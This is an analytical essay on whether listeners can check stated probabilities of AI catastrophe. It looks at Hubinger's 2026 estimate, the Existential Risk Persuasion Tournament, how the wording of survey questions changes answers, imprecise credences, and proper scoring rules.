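# Can listeners verify stated probabilities of AI catastrophe, and does it matter?

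## What does a stated probability of AI catastrophe claim, and what could be checked?

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term began as half-joking shorthand among people discussing the risks of AI on internet forums. It reached the newspapers in 2023, when well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly of those risks. Executives, academics and critics of the industry now give such numbers in interviews, ranging from practically zero to above 99%. The numbers are hard to check because a listener cannot observe what the speaker believes, and if the disaster happened, it would be too late for anyone to use the answer.

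In September 2026, Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans reached an unusually large audience. Hubinger leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He posted the estimate on X shortly after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest at the conduct of the AI companies. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes the post: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks the ablest people. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* also reports that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried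 about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people saw Hubinger's post as either a disastrous slip in communications or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Those who call it a slip think he sincerely raised an alarm that his employer might have preferred to keep quieter, while those who call it marketing think the alarm advertises the power of the product. Two objections to the marketing story are inconclusive. *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, in The Information, noted that the post could complicate the share sale, but companies misjudge their own publicity. In Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Coxon claims that insiders hold back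 in public, but Coxon is one witness. The quarrel over motives also leaves out a more basic question, which is what the 10% is a probability of.

### One name, several events

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. A stated probability is the number the person reports, which may differ from their credence. Both numbers must refer to a claim, and "doom" isn't one until someone specifies the event, the time limit and any conditions.

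Hubinger gave more detail than most. He named the event as the death of all humans, set a limit of ten years, and stated no condition. He didn't give an exact probability, since "above 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. Listeners can also infer something about how the number breaks down from his remark about superintelligence. If nearly all the risk comes from superintelligence, and if he gives it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade (an invented figure), then he must put the chance of extinction, once superintelligence exists, above 20%.

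News reports left out some of this precision. A CBS News headline reported a more than 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans, which, read strictly, is the probability that this is possible, rather than that it will happen. The Information wrote that Hubinger's company believes AI could kill all humans within a decade. The post uses "we" only for the claim that AI "could" do so, which a person with a credence of one in a thousand might also endorse. The decade and the 10% are Hubinger's own estimates.

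*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the odds at 10–25% that something will go "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The quotation contains no date, and the event it describes is much broader than extinction. A lasting worldwide dictatorship would surely qualify, and so might an engineered plague that most people survive. Axios cites a later version of this estimate (25% that things go "really, really badly"), alongside Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction, as evidence that influential people have echoed Hubinger's position for years. They may have, but Amodei's number can't show it, because someone could consistently accept his 25% and give extinction a probability of 2%.

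The philosopher Toby Ord puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at about 10%. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". That is broader than extinction, as Rose Hadshar points out in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how people forecast. Ord's estimate would include a future in which people survive in a permanently ruined world, but Hubinger's would not.

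A time limit can also run from an event instead of ending on a calendar date. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a probability of roughly 50% that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and roughly 20% to an AI takeover. A journalist might print either number as his p(doom), and the ten-year period for the larger one begins only when someone builds the AI.

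Conditions do the most damage to comparisons, because speakers so often leave them unsaid. In a 2023 survey of people at the leading AI conferences, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The question asked them to assume AI that outperforms humans on all tasks. To get from such an answer to an unconditional probability one multiplies by the chance that this AI arrives at all:

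P(catastrophe by a date) ≈ P(such AI in time) × P(catastrophe by that date, given such AI)

A respondent who answers 10% to the survey question, and who thinks the AI has a 30% chance of arriving in time, holds an unconditional probability of about 3%, leaving out catastrophes caused by weaker AI. A stated probability can also depend on unstated assumptions about what people will do in the meantime. Some speakers give the chance of disaster if companies and governments carry on as now, while others allow for the laws and safety work they expect. Listeners can't tell from the number alone which the speaker means.

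Low estimates have the same problem. Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers it effectively zero. For most purposes, one in ten thousand and one in a billion are both effectively zero. But for a disaster that kills eight billion people, the first corresponds to 800,000 expected deaths and the second to eight. A listener who hears only "effectively zero" cannot tell which probability LeCun would defend.

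Even careful compilers end up listing probabilities of different events together. Hadshar lists several estimates of AI catastrophe side by side, with the definitions in footnotes. For Metaculus, a forecasting website, the event is an AI failure that cuts the world's population by more than 10%. For an older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, it is a superintelligent AI killing a billion people, which is a similar death toll. The third estimate, about 14% by 2070, comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of four steps, each assuming the ones before it. He gave 65% to advanced planning systems becoming feasible, 80% to strong incentives to deploy them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 65% to some deployed systems seeking power with very harmful results, for a product of 13.5%. But "very harmful"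 here means roughly a trillion dollars of damage, which could happen with few deaths. His figure for an existential catastrophe was 5%. Given these differences, it is unsurprising that the economists Growiec and Prettner, who wanted such estimates as inputs for a growth model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), settled for illustrative scenarios and called their own figures rough guesses.

### Meaning, sincerity and accuracy

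A listener could check any of three things about a stated probability, and much of the public argument comes from confusing them.

A stated probability of AI catastrophe has a clear meaning if its words identify an event well enough that two people who disagree about AI would still agree afterwards on whether it had occurred. The statement is sincere if the probability matches the speaker's credence, which is how likely the speaker actually thinks the event is. Accuracy is how well credences fit the world. Judging it takes many forecasts, because a single event happening or not happening is compatible with almost any probability other than 0 or 1.

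Calibration is one part of accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that it rains on about 30 of the 100 days for which she said 30%. Two perfectly calibrated forecasters can still differ in accuracy if one knows more than the other. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives an example using the Brier score, which penalizes the distance between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. A forecaster who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time scores about 0.13, close to the best in that project's tournament. Someone who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32, around the middle of the field.

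Each check can succeed while the other two fail. This is easiest to see in invented cases, where we can decide what the speaker really thinks.

Suppose a lobbyist testifies that AI has a 40% chance of reducing the human population below 5,000 by the end of 2100. His statement has a clear meaning, since anyone can understand the event. But his actual credence is 1%, and he picked 40% because it sounded urgent. He is also a bad forecaster. Across the hundreds of other questions to which he privately assigned 1%, the event happened about a fifth of the time.

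Suppose a programmer tells a friend that her p(doom) is 30%. She does not say which outcome she has in mind, so her friend cannot tell whether she means extinction or mass unemployment. Her credences are also poor in general, and things to which she gives a 30% chance hardly ever happen. Although she reports her belief sincerely, and her friend may learn something about her mood, the friend learns very little about AI.

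In the last case, a professional forecaster has been superbly calibrated across a thousand settled questions and privately gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 3%. On television he says there is a fifty-fifty chance that "it all goes wrong", because the producer likes it. His credences fit the world as well as anyone's, but his statement doesn't specify a definite event or report what he believes.

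Compared with these cases, the dispute about Hubinger is narrow. The meaning of his statement is fairly clear, and the charge of fear marketing concerns his sincerity. If the charge were proved, the 10% would no longer be evidence of what Hubinger believes, but the risk itself would be unchanged. If everyone instead accepted that he was sincere, they would know one informed man's credence and would still need a reason to think that credences like his are accurate. The same applies to the executive who dismisses the risk, whose interests a critic can attack just as easily and with just as little effect on the risk.

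According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, whereas almost nobody outside would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. If insiders do talk this way, a listener may misjudge how firm the speaker's estimate is, even when the event is clearly defined.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the most careful attempt to define what stated probabilities of catastrophe mean and to collect them from many people at once. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. The others were superforecasters, people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions a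 year or two ahead.

Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Bridget Williams, in another post for the same institute, reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's results table counts 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate, and that participants revised their forecasts again before the end. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers offered prizes for written reasoning that helped others forecast better.

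The questions had explicit thresholds. Extinction meant that AI causes human extinction or reduces the world's population below 5,000. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar reports these medians:

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
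| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The headline figures for extinction by 2100 are 0.38% and 3%, which differ by a factor of about eight. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's view in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

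The 3% deserves some caution because it is the median of 29 people who were not a random sample of the field. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people regard AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. (A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes these shares from the full report.) The superforecasters' estimates have a different weakness, because their track records come from short-range questions that mostly had little to do with AI.

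Estimates can be compared once the event and the date are fixed. Hubinger's ten years run to 2036, and his event is nearly the same as the tournament's extinction. His minimum of 10% is about nine times what the AI experts gave for the longer period to 2050 and more than 300 times the superforecasters' figure. Hubinger and the forecasters disagree about the risk itself, though this may be because they judged it at different times. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

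A survey after the tournament measured how much an unstated condition can change a forecast. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered it, the median probability of extinction by 2100 had been 0.225%. It rose to 1% when they were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour) had arrived by 2070. For extinction by 2200 under the same assumption, the median was 3%, more than thirteen times the original figure. The corresponding medians for AI experts were 2%, 6% and 7%. The medians could rise this far without anyone changing their mind about AI, though part of the change may have come from the follow-up not repeating the exact definition of extinction.

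The tournament made the meaning of its forecasts about as clear as anyone has, though a future judge would still have to decide whether AI "caused" a collapse in which it was one factor among several. The accuracy of most of the forecasts can't be checked yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that by 2025 the institute had outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on matters such as AI benchmarks and the cost of hydrogen, but the forecasts of extinction by 2100 have most of a century left to run. It is less clear whether sincerity can be checked. The organisers could not pay on the outcome, so they paid for good predictions of what other participants would say, and a person can predict other people's numbers well without reporting their own honestly. Payment also cannot settle whether a participant who typed 0.38% had a credence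 that definite, given that answers about extinction can shift enormously with the format of the question.

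## Does the speaker have a definite credence for the number to match?

A stated probability can only match a credence if the speaker has one, and people will answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. Someone asked for the probability that their neighbour owns a tent will give a number, though they probably didn't have one in mind a minute earlier. A stated 10% for AI catastrophe could be produced the same way. If so, a listener who wants to know whether the speaker is sincere may have no credence to check the number against.

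### Credence as a disposition to bet

Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (written in 1926), and Bruno de Finetti, in *Foresight* (1937), gave the classic account of what a definite credence is. For de Finetti, your credence in an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. For example, suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. A woman who would buy it at any price below $30 and sell it at any price above $30 has a credence of 0.3 in rain. She can have this credence without ever having thought of the number, as long as she is disposed to trade this way.

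Suppose she charges $30 for the rain ticket and $65 for a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry. A customer who buys both spends $95 and collects $100 whatever the weather, so she loses $5. De Finetti showed that to rule out guaranteed losses like this, people must set prices that obey the rules of probability.

On this account, there is a fact about whether a speaker is sincere. A man who says 40% but would gladly sell such tickets for $2 doesn't have a credence of 40%. But the account fails for human extinction. The $100 would be worthless after extinction, so the ticket is worth about nothing however likely the buyer thinks extinction is. The account therefore implies, absurdly, that everyone's credence in extinction is roughly zero.

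Ramsey thought bets were a "fundamentally sound" way to measure belief but an inexact one, because an extra dollar matters less to the rich, some people enjoy gambling while others hate it, and the offer of a bet may change a person's opinion. His own theory therefore used preferences among outcomes of any kind, not just sums of money. But people can find such choices hard to make when the outcomes are rare or terrible. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), a paper on building a medical model, describes an attempt to use lotteries to obtain probabilities from experts on oesophageal cancer. The experts often found the lotteries very hard to conceive because the situations were rare or unethical, and a lottery involving extinction would have both problems.

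In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object to treating a credence as a disposition to bet. They imagine a Zen monk who looks out over a valley, confident that one mountain stands on the far side and another does not. He is indifferent among all things, so he has no preferences and no price for any bet. If such a monk is possible, a credence can't be the same thing as a disposition to bet. Eriksson and Hájek suggest treating degree of belief as a basic notion, which we understand through its role in our theories of thought and action rather than by defining it in terms of something else.

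I think the monk is convincing as an objection to the definition.

This objection weakens betting less as evidence of credence, since most people care about money and most of their bets reflect what they expect. It also means that a speaker can have a credence in extinction even though no bet would reveal it. How definite that credence is remains an open question.

### A range instead of a point

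Many people don't have the single price de Finetti assumed, at which they would switch from buying to selling. Offered a ticket that pays $100 if some unfamiliar event happens, someone might buy it for at most $2, sell it for at least $20, and decline to trade at any price in between. Philosophers say such a person has an imprecise credence, which is better described by a range such as 2% to 20% than by any single number in it.

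A simple choice between bets can test whether a person has a definite credence. Suppose someone can choose between $100 if an AI system causes a disaster that kills a million people by 2036 (an event they could survive to collect on) and $100 if they draw a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. A person with a credence of exactly 10% will have no preference if ten of the balls are red, and will choose the urn if eleven are. A person with an imprecise credence may have no preference whether ten, eleven or fifteen are red.

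Some public statements suggest that the speaker has no definite credence. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". His words fit someone who finds 10% acceptable and might say the same of 5% or 20%, rather than someone with a definite credence of 10%. Hubinger, whose "greater than 10%" appears in L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), may have a definite credence that he preferred not to state, or he may be sure only that the chance exceeds 10%.

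Philosophers disagree about whether imprecise credences are rational. James Joyce has defended them, arguing that thin evidence doesn't support a definite number, so a person who adopts one goes beyond the evidence. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) argues against them. Suppose your credence in some event ranges from 10% to 80%. One bet costs you $10 if the event happens and wins you $15 if it doesn't, and another bet does the reverse. Each bet looks bad at some credences in your range, so you may refuse each when it's offered. But taking both guarantees a $5 gain, and Elga thinks a rational person who knows both bets are coming wouldn't refuse both. Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that a sensible person would treat the two bets as a package. Elga's argument concerns how people ought to think, so it doesn't show that Hinton, or anyone else, actually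 has a sharp credence about extinction.

### What would it be to lie about a credence?

Most discussions of lying concern people who flatly believe or disbelieve what they say, but Neri Marsili, in *Lying and Certainty* (2018), considers speakers who are unsure. He proposes that a plain assertion is insincere if the speaker thinks it more likely false than true. By this test, a campaigner who says "AI will kill everyone" with a credence of 30% is insincere, even though 30% is alarming. A campaigner with a credence of 55% passes, but his listeners can't tell him apart from someone whose credence is 99%.

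A stated probability needs a different test, because the speaker is reporting the degree of belief itself. If the speaker has a definite credence, the number only has to match it, allowing for rounding.

Interests can shape a stated probability without the speaker giving a number they reject. Suppose two people both have a credence ranging from 1% to 20%. One works for a campaign and says 20%, while the other works for an AI company and says 1%. Both numbers are within the range, so it is hard to call either a lie. But each speaker has chosen the end that suits their employer, and listeners will wrongly conclude that the two disagree about the risk. If both had said "somewhere between 1% and 20%", listeners would have seen that they agree.

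If a speaker made up the number on the spot, they had no earlier credence to misreport. They still mislead the listener by implying that the number is a considered judgment. They may even come to believe the number after saying it in public.

### The same people say 2% and 1 in 30 million

If people had definite credences about extinction, the way a researcher asked for them should make little difference. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this, more or less by accident, in a survey of the public that accompanied its 2022 tournament. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the survey in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Several hundred people recruited online gave a median probability of 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, between the medians of the superforecasters and the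 experts.

The researchers then went back to the same people and showed them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. This time respondents answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for AI-caused extinction fell from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

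Respondents switched from percentages to "1 in X" and also saw examples, some of them extremely unlikely, so we can't tell from the result which change mattered. To separate the effects, researchers would need to randomly assign respondents to four groups, using each format with and without examples.

When the institute repeated the exercise without the least likely examples, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger notes that they may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answer means that the catastrophe is as unlikely as anything on the list, so the number depends on which examples the researcher includes.

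The answer format can also affect the number a speaker gives. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "a 5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone expressing a fixed level of worry might therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in "1 in X" form. In *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy*, college students judged how likely they were to have answered general-knowledge questions correctly. Those who estimated how many they would get right out of 100 gave lower answers and claimed certainty less often than those who gave a probability. These findings make a format effect plausible, but they don't come close to explaining a factor of 600,000.

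The tiny number may be the real one, and 2% an artefact of using percentages. Karger tells an anecdote that points this way. A journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI will cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist and then gave a figure of about 15%. She seems to have used the number to convey a mood.

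But 1 in 30 million is also an extraordinary claim. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that anyone who calculates a tiny probability must allow for mistakes in the argument behind it:

P(extinction) = P(extinction, given a sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(extinction, given a flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

Suppose someone has an argument that puts the risk at 1 in 30 million, gives that argument a 1% chance of being flawed, and would put the risk at 1 in 1,000 if it were. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1 in 100,000 to the total risk, which is 300 times the original estimate. To defend 1 in 30 million, a person would need almost complete confidence in their reasoning about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Few of the survey's respondents could have had that confidence. It seems more likely that most of them had no definite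 credence in this range and constructed one in response to both questions.

As of September 2024, Karger said, the institute hadn't tried the change of format on experts or superforecasters. The effect may be smaller for them, because many of the experts had considered the question for years and superforecasters have far more practice with probabilities than the public does. But it could still be large. If the change moved the experts' median by a factor of 100 instead of 600,000, their 3% would become 0.03%.

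The institute does take the problem seriously. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, write that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. They proposed tests in which the right answer is known. Karger demonstrated the idea on Rodriguez during the interview. She first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she revised her guess to about 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly 1 in 50,000. Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of the institute, was by then leading an experiment in which some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, though from only a few hundred people. Success on questions like the one about stings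 would show that a method helps people express small probabilities, but not that they have good grounds for a probability about AI.

### Fifty per cent and other survey answers

Answers of 50% can cause trouble, as small probabilities do. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), argued that many people who answer 50% are using the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. Such answers distort the mean. If ninety people give an event 1% and ten who have no idea say 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is 5.9%, which isn't close to what anyone believes.

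A listener can face the same ambiguity with a single speaker. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at roughly half and compares it to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He may have weighed the arguments and found them balanced, or he may mean that nobody can tell what will happen. It would be surprising to hear him say 30% next month only in the first case.

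Researchers can try to prevent the confusion by explaining the scale. The instructions in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, told respondents that 50% means an event is equally likely to occur or not. Asking people to choose among ranges may make the confusion worse. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event about AI risk, where the audience chose among ranges of probability for AI-caused extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer fell in the 40% to 60% range, which is also where someone with no idea would tend to answer. When AI researchers typed their own numbers for a similar question in 2023, their median was 5%. The two groups differed in many other ways, including that the Harvard audience had chosen to attend the event, so we can't tell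 how much of the gap is due to the ranges.

Those AI researchers took part in the largest series of surveys on the subject, which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. Its organisers have found since the first round that wording affects answers. In that round, they asked some respondents for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for the probability of the event by a given year. A person with definite credences should give consistent answers to both questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the framing affected the answers to all the prediction questions, and that the organisers averaged over the two framings.

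In the 2023 round, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked one group for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They asked another group for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome. The median answers were 5% and 10%, respectively. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause the disaster, so the second probability ought to be no higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

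In the latest round, which Grace and colleagues published in September 2026 from answers they collected in December 2024, the median on the general question rose to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51% of respondents gave at least 10% when the researchers pooled three versions of the question. The median is fragile because people like round numbers. If two or three respondents in every hundred had said 5% instead of 10%, the pooled median would have dropped below 10%. The doubling of the median since 2023 therefore needn't mean that the typical researcher became twice as worried.

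The same survey contains a much larger inconsistency about timing. Respondents gave even odds that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. According to Portfolio, the researchers say the reason is unclear, though the different definitions and framings may contribute. Anyone who bases an estimate of catastrophe on when such machines will arrive will get very different results from the two dates.

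Sometimes the people who run the survey share the confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts about the future of AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In one report, the institute stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a scenario of "rapid" progress. But it had asked the experts what percentage of the panel's members would choose that scenario in 2030. The two percentages can differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%, more than twice her own credence. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the problem. It had asked the more complicated question because it can count the panel's votes in 2030 and score the answers. But at least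 one respondent has said he misread the question, so the 23% probably mixes answers to different questions.

### Would people answer differently for money?

People also use survey answers to show support for their side, which is another reason, besides wording, to doubt that the answers reveal credences. John Bullock and colleagues, in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, such as how the economy fared under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers cut the gap between the parties by more than half. The gap shrank further when the researchers also paid people for saying they didn't know. Markus Prior and colleagues, in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), likewise found that paying for accuracy narrowed partisan differences in reports about the economy.

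These experiments show that unpaid answers can be a poor guide to what people believe, even when people gain nothing from lying except the pleasure of supporting their party. The effect of paying for "don't know" answers suggests that part of the original disagreement came from people who had no firm belief and answered out of loyalty. Someone with no firm belief about AI catastrophe might likewise say 50% because they loathe AI companies, or zero because they loathe the doomsayers.

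We can't conclude that unpaid answers about AI are mostly cheering, because nobody has shown that researchers who answer a long professional survey behave like partisans. Besides making people honest, payment may make them think harder or guess which answer the experimenters will count as correct. More importantly, the experimenters could look up the answers to the economic questions. Nobody can pay a respondent for being right about extinction, so the experiment can't be repeated directly on that question.

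### Reporting ignorance separately

If many speakers lack a definite credence, perhaps we should stop asking them for a single number. Lohn (2026) argues for this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. He starts by asking how likely a six-sided die is to land on a star when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

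Lohn gives three answers. You know that one of the six sides has a star, which supports a confidence of 1/6, which he calls Belief. You know that only two sides are blank, so up to four could have stars, which gives a Plausibility of 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The third answer depends on that assumption. If you instead treat each hidden side as equally likely to have a star or be blank, the probability is 5/12.

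For AI, Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will occur, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, the parts would be 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He then calculates a probability by dividing the first part by the sum of the first two, which leaves ignorance out.

Experts can state the same probability while differing greatly in how much they think they don't know. In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group worried about AI gave extinction by 2100 a probability of 25%. Lohn notes that this figure could come from an expert who assigns 25% to catastrophe, 75% to safety and nothing to ignorance, or from one who assigns 0.1% to catastrophe, 0.3% to safety and 99.6% to ignorance. A policymaker would want to know which kind of expert gave the figure. The sceptics in the same study gave 0.1%. Lohn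 shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differ only in how strong they find the case against it and how much they think they don't know.

That is a useful point about what numbers can mean, though Lohn has no evidence that the two groups thought this way. His method also has awkward results. If an expert finds slight evidence for catastrophe and none against it, and is otherwise ignorant, Lohn's formula gives a probability of 100%. He also combines the views of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. If they attribute the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule used. He acknowledges that the rules can lead to "strange and varied outcomes".

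The die is also an easier case than AI, because everyone knows it has six sides. An expert who says she is 99.6% ignorant about extinction has nothing comparable to count, and may have made up that number as freely as someone else makes up a p(doom). Lohn accepts that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". His practical advice still holds, because it only requires also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Hinton could answer both questions without pretending to know how to estimate the risk.

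## What would the outcome show about the forecast?

Suppose Anna puts the probability that AI kills everyone within the next ten years at 10%, and Ben puts it at 60%. Ten years later, everyone is still here. Many people would say that Anna was right and Ben was wrong, but both had allowed for survival. Anna gave it a probability of 90% and Ben gave it 40%, so survival favours her forecast over his by

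0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 to 1

A likelihood ratio compares how probable each forecast made the actual outcome. If a listener knew that the true risk was either 10% or 60%, and began with no preference between them, survival should leave him about 69% confident in Anna's 10%. That is weak evidence, only slightly stronger than a single toss that lands heads when a coin is either fair or two-headed, which favours the two-headed coin by 2 to 1.

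Survival does even less to separate lower forecasts. If Anna had said 1% and Ben 10%, the ratio would be 0.99/0.9, or 1.1 to 1. If they gave the same numbers for each new decade, the evidence would take 320 years of survival to reach 20 to 1. Even wider disagreement hardly changes this. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey of AI experts whose answers about extinction within five years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The highest is ten billion times the lowest, yet five years of survival would favour the lowest by only 1.11 to 1.

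Extinction would distinguish between such forecasts far better than survival would, but nobody would be left to compare them. Anyone able to check the outcome will therefore find that it favours the lower probability, usually by very little. A critic who points out in 2036 that the catastrophe Hubinger warned of hasn't happened will have only weak evidence against the forecast.

All of this concerns accuracy. The ratio compares 10% with 60%, and it would be the same if Anna privately believed 50% and said 10% to keep her job. To judge her sincerity from outcomes, a listener also has to assume something else, such as that her real credences are usually accurate. If he knew that, and her stated probabilities were badly off across hundreds of questions, he could suspect that she wasn't reporting what she thought. He can't judge her sincerity from one outcome that is compatible with almost any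 probability.

### Why an honest report earns the best score

An outcome can also matter before it arrives, because a forecaster who expects to be scored on it may choose her report to raise her score. Whether this encourages her to report her real credence depends on the scoring formula. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a naive formula, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone with a credence of 80% who reports 80% expects a score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she reports 100%, she expects 0.8, so she does better by exaggerating.

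A proper scoring rule removes this temptation, because under it a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her true credence. The most widely used one, according to Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, is the quadratic rule, which produces the Brier score. Write p for the forecaster's credence and r for her report. Her loss is (1−r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, so she expects to lose

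p(1−r)² + (1−p)r²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pr + r², which is the same as

(r−p)² + p(1−p)

Her report makes no difference to the second term. The first is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes. With a credence of 10%, she expects to lose 0.09 if she says 10%, and 0.18 if she says 40%. (The Good Judgment Project added the squared error for the event to the squared error for its absence, so its scores are twice as large.)

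The rule also rewards knowledge. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes that a forecaster with extra information who makes the best use of it expects a better score under any strictly proper rule, meaning one where only the honest report gives the best expected score.

The incentive to report honestly is weak for unlikely events. Suppose an organiser pays a forecaster $1,000 minus $1,000 times the loss. If she believes the probability is 1% but states 0.1%, she gives up an expected $1,000 × 0.009², or about eight cents. Her employer's goodwill or the success of her campaign could easily be worth more to her than that.

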